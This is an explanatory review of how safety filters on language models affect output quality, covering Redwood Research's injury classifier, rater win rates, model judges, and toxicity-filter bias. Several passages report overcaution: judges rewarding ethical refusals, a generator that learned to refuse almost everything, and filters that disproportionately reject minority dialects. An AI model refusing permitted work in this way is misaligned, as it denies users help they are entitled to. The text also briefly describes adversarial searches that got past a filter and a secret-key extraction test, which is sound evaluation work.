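The result depends on the kind of text the system had to write. Shlegeris warned in *Redwood Research's current project* that fewer than 1% of random fan-fiction excerpts were at all likely to continue with an injury. A comparison on random excerpts would then mostly test whether the filtered system could match the generator where that should be extremely easy. He wrote this before the team measured the base rate of 2.4%, and the finished filters interfered far more than his remark suggests, rejecting a quarter of random completions. His warning still applies to the average, because a loss of 6 points on the most violent tenth of prompts, with no loss on the rest, would also lower the overall win rate by 0.6 points. Shlegeris mentioned a harder test, on excerpts that the original writers had continued with an injury, but the final comparison used random prompts.

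Story continuation also gives a writer unusual freedom. Under the raters' instructions, a continuation had to be little more than a coherent, grammatical sentence that made sense in the story, and Filan pointed out that many sentences meet that standard about equally well. He contrasted this with the board game Go, where a player has to work towards a win and few moves are good enough. Ziegler agreed that the freedom had made quality easier to maintain. For tasks with less freedom, such as writing a story with a prescribed ending, he guessed that a developer couldn't be as conservative without a significant alignment tax. The paper attributes much of the filters' reliability to the strict thresholds that story continuation allowed, but leaves open whether open-ended generation in general would allow them too.

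Each comparison covered only one added sentence, which Ziegler called "easy mode" relative to writing a whole story. A system that filters every sentence of a long story repeatedly steers the plot away from danger, and each safe sentence becomes part of the next prompt. Ziegler expected the text to get boring at some point. A rater who sees only one sentence may find nothing wrong with it, even if twenty like it in a row would make a dull chapter.

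The generator's weakness may also have helped the filtered system. The researchers had mistakenly trained the generator on the beginning of an alphabetical list of files, which contained a lot of fan fiction about Alex Rider, a teenage spy. When a prompt asked the narrator for his name, the generator answered "Alex" about 70% of the time. Ziegler acknowledged to Filan that filtered text can more easily match the quality of a poor generator's output. Filan thought the examples in the paper didn't show a serious problem, and Ziegler agreed they seemed acceptable. The same filter might reduce the quality of a better generator's output more, if its most original sentences also had high harm scores, but the experiment used only one generator, so it couldn't test this.

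### The authors' reassessment

The low injury rates apply to random prompts and completions. People who deliberately searched for failures still found them, including some in which a character unmistakably died. Redwood Research discussed one of these in a September 2022 follow-up post, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*. The filter had given it a harm score of 0.0010, below every threshold in the experiment. To block it, a developer would have had to cut the final filter's threshold almost in half, and another such example might have scored even lower.

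The post also shows how much the filter depended on its threshold. At a cut-off of 0.5, it would have passed more than 99% of a held-out set of software-assisted rewrites, most of which contained injuries. The researchers thought their models were too small to learn much from about 6,000 examples of this kind. In the paper, they had expected larger filters to do substantially better but still make mistakes, because even the best models of the time did not understand many things that people understand.

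Redwood Research had hoped to build a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an injury. In a follow-up post, it conceded that the project fell well short. The extra training on misleading examples had not reduced the failure rate on random text or eliminated the worst failures. The organisation called the tone of its original announcement "too positive" and regretted giving a misleading impression of what it had accomplished. It also did not claim to have shown that the approach can't work, because mistakes in the training process could explain the weak results. The reassessment concerns how reliably the filter stopped injuries, especially against people trying to get past it, and does not withdraw the comparison of filtered and unfiltered text.

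Ziegler also regretted the broad definition of injury. He told Filan that it gave the filter many ambiguous cases, and that he would have preferred to train the filter on a broad definition but test it only on clear failures, leaving a safety margin between the two. A misunderstanding with the labelling company made the ambiguity worse, because the people who labelled the test snippets had to answer yes or no, with no option for "unsure". A narrower definition would affect both error rates. The final filter's two doubtful misses might no longer count as misses, but some of the borderline sentences that it correctly rejected would become false positives.

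A task in which both kinds of error mattered would have been more informative. Here false positives mattered so little that the researchers could eliminate nearly all failures on random snippets by lowering the threshold. The 100,000 labelled snippets then produced only two or three misses per filter, too few to rank the four filters. If rejecting good sentences had mattered more, the thresholds would have been higher, the misses more frequent, and any advantage of one training method over another easier to detect. Higher thresholds might not have separated these particular filters, though, since Ziegler and colleagues compared them at 20 thresholds between 0.0001 and 0.1 and saw no meaningful difference on random snippets.

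## What a rater win rate measures and what it hides

The final story filter's win rate of 49.4% averages 5,000 comparisons, and the filter could not have affected the result in most of them. How much this figure shows about quality depends on how the researchers paired the texts, which prompts they chose and what they asked the raters.

### Why raters compare pairs

Ziegler and colleagues had raters compare two continuations of the same prompt and choose the better one. They decided against scoring each completion from 1 to 10 because earlier research on human preferences had found such scores hard to calibrate, since one person's 6 may be another's 8. With a comparison, a strict rater and a generous one can make the same choice. Ziegler also told Filan that the win rate was better motivated than the false positive rate, which doesn't reflect how good the replacements are.

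For N prompts, with M pairs of completions for each prompt, the estimated win rate is

Q = (1/N) × the sum over prompts of [(1/M) × the sum of μ over that prompt's pairs],

where μ is 1 if the rater prefers the filtered completion, 0 if the rater prefers the unfiltered one, and 0.5 if the rater has no preference. M can vary between prompts, but every prompt has the same weight in the average. In the direct test, M was 1 and N was 5,000.

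### One set of ratings for every threshold

The offline estimate, which the researchers used to choose the thresholds, starts from pairs in which both completions are unfiltered. The generator writes the two independently, so any completion that passes the filter is one that the filtered system might have delivered, and its partner is an ordinary unfiltered completion. One rating can therefore serve as a comparison of filtered with unfiltered text at any threshold. Suppose raters have judged four pairs for one prompt, with these made-up harm scores:

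| Pair | Score of first completion | Score of second completion | Rater prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0010 | 0.4000 | second |
| 2 | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | neither |
| 3 | 0.0030 | 0.0012 | first |
| 4 | 0.0008 | 0.0200 | first |

At a threshold of 0.002, five completions pass. Those from pairs 1 and 3 lose to their partners, the two in pair 2 get half a point each, and the one from pair 4 wins, which makes 2 points out of 5, or 40%. At 0.01, the first completion of pair 3 also passes, and the win rate rises to 3 out of 6, or 50%. At 0.0004, nothing passes, and the prompt gets zero. The same ratings also work for evaluating a new filter, which only has to score the existing completions.

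Four pairs are enough for a breakfast scene, but for a sword fight they may not include any accepted completions. The researchers therefore estimated, for each prompt, the share r of completions with a harm score below 0.0007, less than half the cut-offs they finally used. They set the number of pairs at log(0.1)/log(1 − r), with a minimum of 4 and a maximum of 100. The formula gives the number of draws needed for a 90% chance of at least one completion below 0.0007. The result is 4 pairs if r is 50% (rounded up to the minimum), 45 if r is 5%, and 100 if r is 1%, where the formula alone would give 229. Because each pair contains two completions, the real chance is about 99% wherever neither limit applies.

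The offline estimate, like the direct test, counts a failure to produce text as a loss. Without this rule, a filter could improve its win rate by blocking all output on difficult prompts. The researchers also tried an alternative in which the system would print a row of dots when it failed, and they estimated how raters would judge the dots. The results were broadly similar.

The researchers based the offline estimate on the same ratings they used to find the strictest threshold that still met their standard. Such a search favours thresholds that look good by luck. The direct test used new completions and new ratings, so it was a fair check on the thresholds they picked.

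### Comparisons that are even by construction

When the filter would also have passed the unfiltered completion, the filtered text wins half the time on average, as in the win-rate formula. Shlegeris pointed out in *Redwood Research’s current project* that paying anyone to judge such pairs is pointless.

The final filter rejected about 26% of random completions. Of the 5,000 comparisons, about 3,680 were therefore even by construction, and only about 1,320 set accepted text against text that the filter would have rejected. The filtered system finished about 30 points short of an even 2,500, and the whole shortfall must come from those 1,320 comparisons, which it lost by roughly 630 to 690. This gives the figure of 47.7% from the previous section, give or take 2.5 points. If 13 of the losses came from prompts for which the filter passed nothing, accepted text won about 48.2% of the remaining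 comparisons. (All of this is arithmetic on the published totals, not a result that Ziegler and colleagues reported.)

A filter that rejects 2% of completions lowers the win rate by 0.6 points if raters prefer the rejected text to its replacement four times out of five. A filter that rejects 60% lowers it by the same amount if raters prefer the rejected text 51% of the time. The win rate alone doesn't show whether a filter rejected a few completions that raters clearly preferred or many that they barely preferred, so a developer who publishes it should also publish the share of completions that the filter rejects.

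The even comparisons probably also explain why the published intervals are so narrow. If each of the 5,000 comparisons were a coin toss, the 95% interval would be ±1.39 points, about twice the published width. But if the researchers followed Shlegeris's reasoning and scored the even comparisons as exact draws, only the others would add uncertainty. The intervals expected on this assumption are close to the published ones for all four filters:

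| Training data of the filter | Completions rejected | Expected interval | Published interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story snippets only | 27% | ±0.72 | ±0.71 |
| With handwritten examples | 29% | ±0.74 | ±0.72 |
| With paraphrases as well | 30% | ±0.75 | ±0.73 |
| With software-assisted rewrites as well | 26% | ±0.71 | ±0.67 |

A few ties among the rated pairs would explain the remaining difference. If raters had instead judged all 5,000 pairs, about three quarters of their answers would have to be ties to produce intervals this narrow.

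### What the average leaves out

The average win rate can hide a loss on the most violent prompts, so developers should also report the win rate separately for prompts with high and low acceptance rates. The offline ratings suit this breakdown because they include up to 100 pairs for each difficult prompt, although the formula gives every prompt the same small weight in the average.

The win rate depends largely on the choice of prompts. Suppose accepted text wins 47.7% of the time against rejected text on every kind of prompt. The overall win rate would then be 49.4% on a test set where the filter rejects 26% of completions, but 47.8% on a set of fight scenes where it rejects 95%, which is below the researchers' floor of 48%. A developer could also halve any shortfall from 50% by adding an equal number of scenes in which the filter blocks nothing. It is safer to draw prompts from the traffic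 the system will serve and to report results separately for a difficult subset chosen in advance. If the test set includes extra prompts of the difficult kind, they have to be given less weight in the overall figure, and it is easy to get the weights wrong. Shlegeris's team once sampled prompts with incorrect weights and then had to work out whether it could still use the ratings.

The researchers chose the 48% floor as a tolerance, and a filter that meets it may still reduce quality. With 26% of completions rejected, a win rate of exactly 48% would mean that accepted text won only 42% of its comparisons with rejected text. The direct test supports a stronger claim about the final filter, that the loss on random prompts was probably no more than 1.3 points. The rule also becomes more permissive as ratings accumulate, because it requires the whole interval to be above 48%. More ratings narrow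 the interval, so a stricter threshold with a lower true win rate can pass. A developer should therefore base the floor on how much loss users would notice or mind.

Shlegeris described the standard of winning almost half the time as "badly behaved", because preferences between systems can be *intransitive*, or run in a circle. Suppose three versions of a system each write sentences of three quality levels, equally often:

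- version A writes sentences of quality 2, 4 and 9
- version B writes sentences of quality 1, 6 and 8
- version C writes sentences of quality 3, 5 and 7

C beats A, B beats C, and A beats B, each in five of the nine possible pairings. A developer who replaced A with C and then C with B would see a win rate of 56% both times and end up with a system that loses to the original. Shlegeris thought this was harmless in Redwood's project, because the team always compared its filters with the same unfiltered generator. But win rates against a common baseline don't show which of two filters is better, so a developer choosing between them should compare their outputs directly.

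The three versions also have the same average quality, 5. A win rate measures how often raters prefer a text, but not by how much. If a filter replaces a sentence of quality 9 with one of quality 5, the filter loses one comparison, the same as if it had replaced a 5 with a 4. Asking raters how much better the preferred text is would reveal a filter that removes a generator's rare brilliant sentences.

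Raters would need longer passages to notice a loss of plot, detail or variety. Filan suggested letting the system write sentence after sentence to see whether injuries turned up, and Ziegler thought quality could be tested this way too. Longer passages would also leave fewer comparisons that are even only because the filter had nothing to reject. If the filter had a 26% chance of rejecting each sentence, independently of the others, only 0.2% of unfiltered 20-sentence passages would contain nothing it rejects. The true share would be higher, because rejections cluster in violent scenes.

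Raters' mistakes can also hide a loss. The people who judged quality had 30 examples and a few bullet points to guide them, much less than the detailed rules for injuries. Filan found quality strikingly subjective. Ziegler agreed but thought the exact measure didn't matter much as long as the team applied it consistently. Consistency doesn't help if some raters choose carelessly. If a third of the answers were random, a true preference of 46.5% would appear as 47.7%. Researchers can detect careless rating by including pairs in which one text is obviously worse, and by measuring how often two raters agree.

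### Scores, benchmarks and variety

Absolute ratings can work if an experiment spreads strict and generous raters evenly. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people each rate eight chatbot answers on seven-point scales, and systematically varied which people saw which type of answer on which topic. Separate scales for helpfulness, satisfaction, frustration and other reactions separated effects that a single preference would have merged. The scales measured the size of a difference as well as its direction.

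A benchmark with an answer key needs no raters and suits tasks such as programming, where an answer is right or wrong. It can detect a loss only if its questions resemble the text that the filter blocks, so the story filter would probably leave scores on an arithmetic test unchanged. A developer could also measure variety by drawing, say, 20 completions for the same prompt with and without the filter and comparing how much they overlap in wording or meaning. Nonsense also increases variety, so this measure is useful only alongside a measure of quality.

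### Whether model judges agree with people

Developers increasingly replace raters with *model judges*, language models instructed to compare or grade texts. According to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), GPT-4 agreed with human preferences between chatbot answers more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another, though this does not show that judges are reliable in every field or at every level of risk. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) investigated known biases towards the first answer shown, longer answers and the judge's own style. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) still found several biases in strong judges, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

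Most of these biases matter little when a judge compares filtered with unfiltered text. Both texts come from the same generator, so a preference for one model's style affects them equally, and randomizing the order removes the advantage of coming first. A preference for cautious text is a more serious problem, because the filter also selects for caution.

Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, found such a preference in two judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. They judged 49,938 pairs of answers that people had already compared on Chatbot Arena, a website where users give a prompt to two models and choose the better answer. Pasch separated *ethical refusals*, which cite harm or rules, from *technical refusals*, which cite a limitation such as a lack of current data. The table converts the published results to win rates, counting ties as half a win.

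| Type of answer | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 51.5% | 50.5% | 51.5% |
| Ethical refusal | 28.5% | 40.5% | 34.5% |
| Technical refusal | 35.5% | 34.0% | 28.5% |

The gap looks even larger if only outright wins count, since ethical refusals won 8% of the time with users and 31% with GPT-4o, partly because users declared far more ties. By either count, both judges were more lenient than users towards ethical refusals. With ties counted as half a win, neither was more lenient towards technical ones. After controlling for the answer's length, its similarity to the prompt and the competing model's behaviour, Pasch found that an ethical refusal reduced the chance of winning by 32 percentage points with users, 23 with Llama and 12 with GPT-4o. Pasch calls this a *moderation bias* and suggests that the judges reward refusals because they were trained to favour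 caution, but doesn't claim that the users are right. Both judges are now old models, so the size of the gap may have changed.

A gap of this size could distort a test of a filter. If a filter replaced a tenth of ordinary answers with ethical refusals, then at the win rates in the table, the overall win rate would fall by 2.3 points with users as judges and by 1.0 with GPT-4o as the judge. Zheng and colleagues found a related mismatch in six reward models, which developers use to score answers during training. The models scored partial answers too low, although users liked them best of all the kinds of refusal.

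Judges are more reliable when they only have to decide whether an answer is a refusal. In *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026), two judges labelled 1,540 responses and agreed closely with a human expert, with a Cohen's kappa above 0.89 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). In *AfriGuard* (2026), human reviewers accepted more than 87% of a judge's safety labels for answers to prompts in African languages. Finer distinctions are harder. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) reports moderate to high agreement between people and GPT-5.5 on the types of refusal and the reasons given. In *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), two judges agreed much better on borderline answers with two categories instead of three.

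Raters agree least on how good a refusal is. *PsychoSafe* (2026) tested refusals meant to be psychologically helpful. Two human annotators agreed closely on whether a text refused, with a kappa of 0.85, but agreed little on whether it was psychologically well grounded (0.20) or relevant (0.29). The model judge scored the psychological grounding 0.56 points higher than one annotator and 0.94 points higher than the other. When people disagree this much, no judge can match all of them, and a test of quality needs many raters per text.

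The direction of a judge's mistakes matters as well as their number. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on models that process audio, compared a judge with human annotators on 500 responses and found 90.8% agreement. The judge labelled 43 safe responses unsafe because of their topic and missed only three unsafe ones. If a developer used such a judge to check what a filter had blocked, the same alarming words might trigger both, and the filter's false positive rate would look too low. Judges can also be too lenient. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), a model answered a Telugu prompt with step-by-step instructions for an unauthorised deepfake advertisement, and the judge accepted the answer because it ended with a short section on ethics.

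Asking the same judge repeatedly doesn't solve the problem. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) collected three judgments per response with differently worded instructions, and warns that all three may share a systematic error. Before using a model judge, a developer should compare it with several human raters on pairs of accepted and rejected text, since a judge that recognises refusals well may still misjudge a redrawn story.

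### A test for concentrated losses

A random sample contains too few difficult prompts to measure a loss on them. If 1% of prompts are difficult, a sample of 5,000 includes about 50, enough to estimate their win rate only to within 14 points. Even if the filtered text won just 30% of those comparisons, the overall win rate would fall by only 0.2 points, well within the published margin of error. A test that could detect such a loss might work as follows:

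1. Collect prompts from the traffic that the system will serve, and estimate each one's acceptance rate by running the filter on repeated completions. This takes computing time but no raters.
2. Sort the prompts into four bands, with acceptance rates above 90%, from 50% to 90%, from 10% to 50%, and below 10%. Before anyone rates them, set a minimum win rate for accepted against rejected text in each band.
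3. For 1,000 prompts in each band, have people compare one accepted with one rejected completion, in random order and at the length that users will receive, and ask how much better the preferred one is. Prompts for which the filter rejects nothing need no rating, and those for which it accepts nothing count as losses.
4. For some prompts in each band, show raters several filtered and several unfiltered completions side by side, so that they can notice repetition.
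5. Approve the threshold only if the whole confidence interval is above the minimum in every band. Calculate the overall win rate by weighting each band by its share of traffic.

The main comparison needs at most 4,000 ratings, fewer than the 5,000 comparisons in the direct test, and measures the preference in each band to within about 3 points.

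## Experiments with toxic-language filters and with generators trained to suit a filter

Before the story experiment, several research groups had built filters against insults, slurs and other toxic language. Some found no measurable loss in average quality, but researchers who separated their results by subject and dialect found large losses for minority groups. More recent work tries to reduce the loss in quality from filtering by training the generator to suit its filter, or by having several models vote on each draft.

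### Filters in chatbots

Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, added a filter to BlenderBot, a chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters. The filter checked both the user's message and the bot's reply. If it flagged either, the bot changed the subject by proposing a topic picked at random from a list of 1,087 safe ones, which for the user is much like a refusal.

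The researchers measured safety using 180 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot, with three people judging each new reply. Without a filter, 55% of BlenderBot's replies were acceptable. Filtering with an older classifier raised this to 78.2%, the researchers' own classifier to 87.2%, and a version trained on about 5,000 further provocations to 94.4%. To measure quality, the researchers had crowdworkers read one conversation with a filtered bot and one with the unfiltered bot, and found no significant difference in which bot they would rather talk to at length.

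One reason is that the best filter rarely intervened when people chatted normally, so most of the text that raters compared was effectively unfiltered. The filter would have intervened much more often in other kinds of conversation. The researchers also trained versions of the chatbot to change the subject without a separate filter. One of these did so in 0.4% of its replies to polite conversations written by crowdworkers, but in 97.2% of its replies to Reddit threads. A quality test on polite conversations would provide almost no information about how that bot behaves on Reddit.

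The classifier trained on provocations also interrupted ordinary chat less often than many of the others, although it stopped more offensive replies. A developer can achieve both only by improving the classifier, not by moving a threshold.

Google's chatbot LaMDA had another way to limit the loss. As *LaMDA* (2022) describes, the system wrote several candidate replies, discarded those whose predicted safety was below a threshold, and delivered the best of the rest. It ranked them by

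3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting),

where each P is the model's estimate of the probability that raters would describe the reply that way. Suppose the system writes 16 candidates, as LaMDA did before its fine-tuning, and the filter rejects four. If safety and quality are unrelated, the top-ranked candidate survives three times out of four, and otherwise a close rival usually replaces it. The method fails on difficult prompts. At an acceptance rate of 5%, the filter rejects all 16 candidates 44% of the time.

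Google reported significant gains in both safety and quality, but it had also retrained the generator on 800,000 selected turns of dialogue, so the gains can't be attributed to the filter alone. A fair test of the filter also has to rank the unfiltered candidates, because a filtered and ranked reply may easily beat a single unfiltered one because of the ranking.

The three-part quality score is useful for testing filters, because raters who check only whether a reply makes sense will miss a filter that lets through only bland text. *LaMDA* gives the example of a trivial program that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok". Raters found 70% of its replies sensible, a higher share than some large chatbots achieved at the time.

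### When raters disagree with the harm score

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, a DeepMind paper, is the closest forerunner of the story experiment and used a similarly strict threshold. The researchers filtered the output of a generator with 1.4 billion parameters at a toxicity score of 0.01. The system drew up to four completions and delivered the first one below the threshold, or the lowest-scoring one if none passed. The researchers measured the result with a different classifier, the widely used Perspective API, because a filter judged by its own scores will look perfect.

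The filter worked well by this measure. For harmless prompts, the chance that at least one of 25 completions had a toxicity score above 0.5 fell from 44% to 5%. For toxic prompts, it fell from 87% to 31%. Raters found the filtered text as comprehensible and grammatical as before, and about as consistent with the prompt. These were easy tests, however, since the unfiltered generator already scored between 0.92 and 0.98 out of 1 on all three.

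The researchers also tried removing toxic documents from the training data and steering the generator away from toxic text as it wrote. When they applied strong measures, or several at once, raters increasingly disagreed with Perspective, and most of the remaining text it scored as probably toxic was harmless. A description of a beer with fennel pollen scored 0.90, and a passage about truffle oil scored 0.87. This is the base-rate effect again, because detoxification had made toxic text rare. A developer who keeps tightening the filter to lower the automatic score may therefore remove harmless text without making the output any safer.

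Raters are an imperfect standard too, because they agreed only moderately about toxicity, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure similar to Cohen's kappa) of 0.48. The instructions didn't make clear whether to rate a neutral report about a war, or a text that quoted an insult to object to it, as toxic.

### Whose text the filters reject

The classifier's mistakes were systematic. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of the DeepMind generator's completions, but in 4.1% of those that Perspective scored above 0.5. For a generator trained on strictly filtered data, the word appeared in 30.2% of the completions scored above 0.5. One of the researchers read 50 of these flagged completions and judged 32% harmless, 34% toxic and 34% unclear.

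Dialect had a similar effect. Perspective scored 27.9% of sampled tweets in African-American English above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of those in what the researchers call White-Aligned English. The tweets themselves may have differed in toxicity. But when the researchers used such tweets as prompts, Perspective rated the completions of African-American English prompts as more toxic, while human raters found the two sets about equally toxic. The raters judged only 100 completions per group, which may be too few to detect a modest difference.

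The DeepMind results also roughly show how unevenly a strict output filter rejects text about different groups. The researchers ran filters over Wikipedia sentences and reported an upper limit on how much each filter raised the loss per token. In this calculation, every rejected sentence adds the same penalty, so each limit is proportional to the number of rejected sentences per token.

| Subject of the sentences | Limit at a threshold of 0.05 | Limit at a threshold of 0.01 |
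|---|---|---|
| Male actors | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Female actors | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| European Americans | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Asian Americans | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| African Americans | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Hispanic Americans | 0.03 | 0.30 |

At the stricter threshold, the filter rejected about 40% more sentences per token about Hispanic Americans than about European Americans. It also rejected roughly 5 to 14 times as many sentences as at 0.05, although these were ordinary encyclopedia sentences about people. (The comparisons are arithmetic on rounded figures, not results that the researchers reported.)

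In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested whether readers notice such effects. They cut tweets in African-American English and versions of them in White-Aligned English in half, and had GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, continue 50 of each kind. They compared the ordinary model with four detoxified versions, one of which used an output filter that drew ten completions and kept the least toxic. Three crowdworkers judged each pair.

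All four methods reduced toxicity but usually lowered quality too, and the loss was consistently larger for prompts in African-American English. The loss was clearest in staying on topic, where every method did worse on these prompts. The output filter was also unusually severe because it always kept the least toxic of ten completions, which changes the text even when all ten are harmless. A filter with a threshold leaves harmless completions alone.

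Stronger detoxification widened the gap between African-American English and White-Aligned English in *perplexity*, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. Ordinary GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English. With one method, which steers the generator word by word, the ratio rose to almost 400 at the strongest setting. This method relies on the same kind of labelled data as an output filter, though it is not one itself.

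Xu, Pathak and colleagues trace the problem to the training data. Crowdworkers who don't know African-American English often mistake it for abuse, and real abuse often names the groups it targets. A classifier trained on this data learns to treat the dialect and the names of the groups as signs of toxicity. Some of the loss occurred because the researchers trained the detoxifiers on online comments and tested them on tweets, but this doesn't readily explain why the loss was greater for African-American English.

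An average can conceal this pattern. Suppose a filter wrongly rejects 20% of acceptable messages from the 5% of users who write in a certain dialect, and 2% of everyone else's. The overall false positive rate is 2.9%, which looks tolerable, yet the filter rejects the smaller group's acceptable messages ten times as often as other users'. Those users can avoid this only by writing in a different dialect. Loss per token is even less informative. The DeepMind researchers point out that a filter could reject every text that mentions a female actor and barely change the loss.

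Resampling may only hide the problem. If the filter rejects completions containing the word "Muslim", the system will resample until it gets one without the word, and the reader receives fluent text that avoids the subject. Xu, Pathak and colleagues mention Microsoft's chatbot Zo, which could discuss Christianity but not Islam. A Muslim user will notice if the chatbot changes the subject every time, even though a rater who sees a single reply may not object.

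A developer can find such losses only by reporting false positive rates separately by dialect and subject, using labels from people who know the dialect. Other labellers may make the same mistake as the filter, and a wrongly rejected message will then count as a correct rejection. These gaps were measured on English text with classifiers from 2021 or earlier. A current filter trained on less biased data could have smaller gaps, but only a new measurement can show that.

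### Training a generator to stay away from the threshold

Many false rejections involve text that scores close to the threshold. A developer can make them rarer by training the generator to write fewer borderline completions. The obvious method is to penalise the generator whenever the filter blocks it, but Ball and Haupt (2026), in *Don't Walk the Line*, argue that this teaches it to write text that only just passes, where the filter is least reliable. (Training a generator against its own filter has other risks, which a later section discusses.)

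Their alternative, *Boundary Guidance*, rewards the generator for staying away from the threshold on either side. The reward for a completion y to a prompt x is

R(x, y) = u(x, y) + |t(x, y) − 0.5|,

where u is a second model's estimate of how useful the completion is, t is the harm score, and 0.5 is the threshold. The argument for the second term is simple. At a well-chosen threshold, delivering the text and blocking it are equally good. As the harm score falls, delivering becomes a better choice, and as it rises, blocking does. The system therefore does worst at the threshold itself. A clearly harmful completion also earns a reward, because the filter can easily catch it.

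Ball and Haupt trained four small generators on 7,880 prompts, a mixture of harmless instructions, harmful questions and attempts to trick the model. The filter was Llama Guard 2. GPT-4.1 judged each system's output for helpfulness from 1 to 4 and for harm from 0 to 3. Blocked completions automatically received the lowest score on both scales.

| Generator | Helpfulness, before and after | Harm, before and after |
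|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2.13, 2.26 | 0.27, 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.72, 2.75 | 0.19, 0.04 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.63, 2.66 | 0.07, 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.77, 2.71 | 0.14, 0.03 |

Harm fell for all four generators. Average helpfulness hardly changed for the three larger ones, and the drop for the largest was not statistically significant. Their averages combine gains of 0.03 to 0.11 points on harmless prompts with losses of 0.18 to 0.33 points on harmful questions. The judge's scale gives some credit for safety advice and safe alternatives, so part of the loss on harmful questions may be useful text that a cautious system could have offered.

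The second term can also make a generator less helpful by itself. When Ball and Haupt removed the usefulness estimate from the reward, the smallest generator learned to refuse almost everything, and its helpfulness on harmless prompts fell from 3.14 to 1.24. The larger generators did about as well as before. With a smaller filter, ShieldGemma-2B, the 7B generator's helpfulness fell from 2.99 to 2.10. Ball and Haupt also tried rewarding more explicit harm in answers to dangerous prompts, so that the filter would catch the answers more easily. The filter caught more of them, but three of the four generators' output became more harmful because some explicit answers got through.

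Ball and Haupt also used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge the generators trained without the usefulness estimate. Its scores, like GPT-4.1's, showed less harm after training, but its helpfulness scores for the 7B and 9B generators fell by 0.24 and 0.20 points, whereas GPT-4.1's rose slightly. The evidence that training reduced harm is therefore stronger than the evidence that it preserved usefulness. Each result comes from a single training run. The experiment compares the trained generators with untrained ones behind the same filter, so it doesn't show that Boundary Guidance is better than simply penalising blocked text.

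The experiments all used a threshold of 0.5, and the method would need changes for a conservative one. With a threshold of 0.002, a perfectly safe completion is only 0.002 away from it, while a blatantly harmful one is 0.998 away. The second term would then reward text that the filter blocks up to 499 times as much as text that it passes. Measuring the distance in log-odds, which spread out very small probabilities, would reduce this imbalance.

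### Letting several models vote

A developer can also leave the generator unchanged and reduce the filter's random errors. Watts and Sokol (2026) propose a method called *Repeated Checking with Regeneration* in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*. A generator writes a draft, and n copies of a checking model vote on it separately. If at least k of them approve, the system delivers the draft. Otherwise the generator writes a new one. Raising k makes the filter stricter, much like lowering a threshold.

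If each checker approves a certain draft with probability a, the draft passes with probability

p = the sum, for i from k to n, of C(n, i) × aⁱ × (1 − a)ⁿ⁻ⁱ,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i checkers out of n. Let p_g and p_b be this probability for good and bad drafts, b the share of drafts that are bad, and c the cost of one check relative to one draft. Then

- the acceptance rate is A = b·p_b + (1 − b)·p_g
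- the failure rate among delivered drafts is b·p_b/A
- the average cost, in multiples of one unchecked draft, is (1 + nc)/A.

This first estimate assumes that checkers approve all bad drafts equally often. A second, more cautious estimate gives each sampled draft its own approval rate, because checkers approve some bad drafts more often than others.

Watts and Sokol tested the system on two tasks. In the first, GPT-4o-mini solved a maths problem and a user then insisted on a wrong answer. In the second, a customer-service bot based on GPT-3.5 had to keep an access key secret from a user who tried to trick it. Six checkers voted, and each test ran until the system had delivered 1,000 drafts.

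| | Maths problem | Secret key |
|---|---|---|
| Bad drafts in the initial sample | 62% | 22% |
| Chance that a checker approves a good draft | 73% | 95% |
| Chance that a checker approves a bad draft | 21% | 18% |
| Failure rate, first estimate | 15.5% | 2.2% |
| Failure rate, second estimate | 17.2% | 4.2% |
| Failure rate, measured | 15.6% | 3.2% |

Both estimates came close. According to the paper, a draft needed four approvals, but its formulas give the published first estimates only if three were enough. With four, the formulas would give failure rates of about 3.7% and 0.35%.

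In the second test, the system rejected 137 drafts, only one of which was acceptable. The main drawback was the extra computation. In the maths test, the generator wrote 2.4 drafts for each one delivered, and with the checks included, each answer took 6.6 times as much computation as an unchecked one. Stopping the vote as soon as the result is certain would reduce this. Neither test measured whether the delivered answers were as useful as unfiltered ones. For example, a bot that replies "I can't do that" to the trick question passes the second test.

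According to the formulas, adding checkers can make failures much rarer. By the second estimate, each tenfold reduction in failures adds about 10 times the cost of an unchecked draft in the maths task and 13 times in the other task. Watts and Sokol extrapolate this to one failure in a trillion, which would cost 109 and 160 times as much as an unchecked draft, respectively.

Such extrapolations depend on what kind of independence the votes have. Separate copies of a model vote independently on a given draft, in that random variation in one vote doesn't affect another, but they are prone to the same errors. If the model approves a bad draft 95% of the time, about 95 of 100 copies will approve it. Watts and Sokol's proof that failures fall exponentially with cost assumes that the draft with the highest approval rate of all possible drafts is safe, and they acknowledge that nobody can fully guarantee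 this when the number of possible drafts is enormous.

A small sample can't rule out an exception. If 2% of drafts contain a mistake that the checkers never notice, a sample of 50 drafts will include no such draft more than a third of the time. The estimated failure rate would then keep falling as checkers were added, while the true rate stayed at 2% or more. Using checkers from different model families would help to the extent that the models make different mistakes.

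## Developers' measurements of production classifiers

General assistants usually refuse a flagged request instead of generating another answer. The filter doesn't change the answers that pass, so developers can measure the loss without raters. The loss consists of the acceptable requests that the filter refuses, plus the cost of running it. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published such measurements for their own filters. Anthropic's recent systems refuse less than 0.1% of all traffic, but error rates on specialist questions can be many times higher than average.

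### Training a filter on written rules

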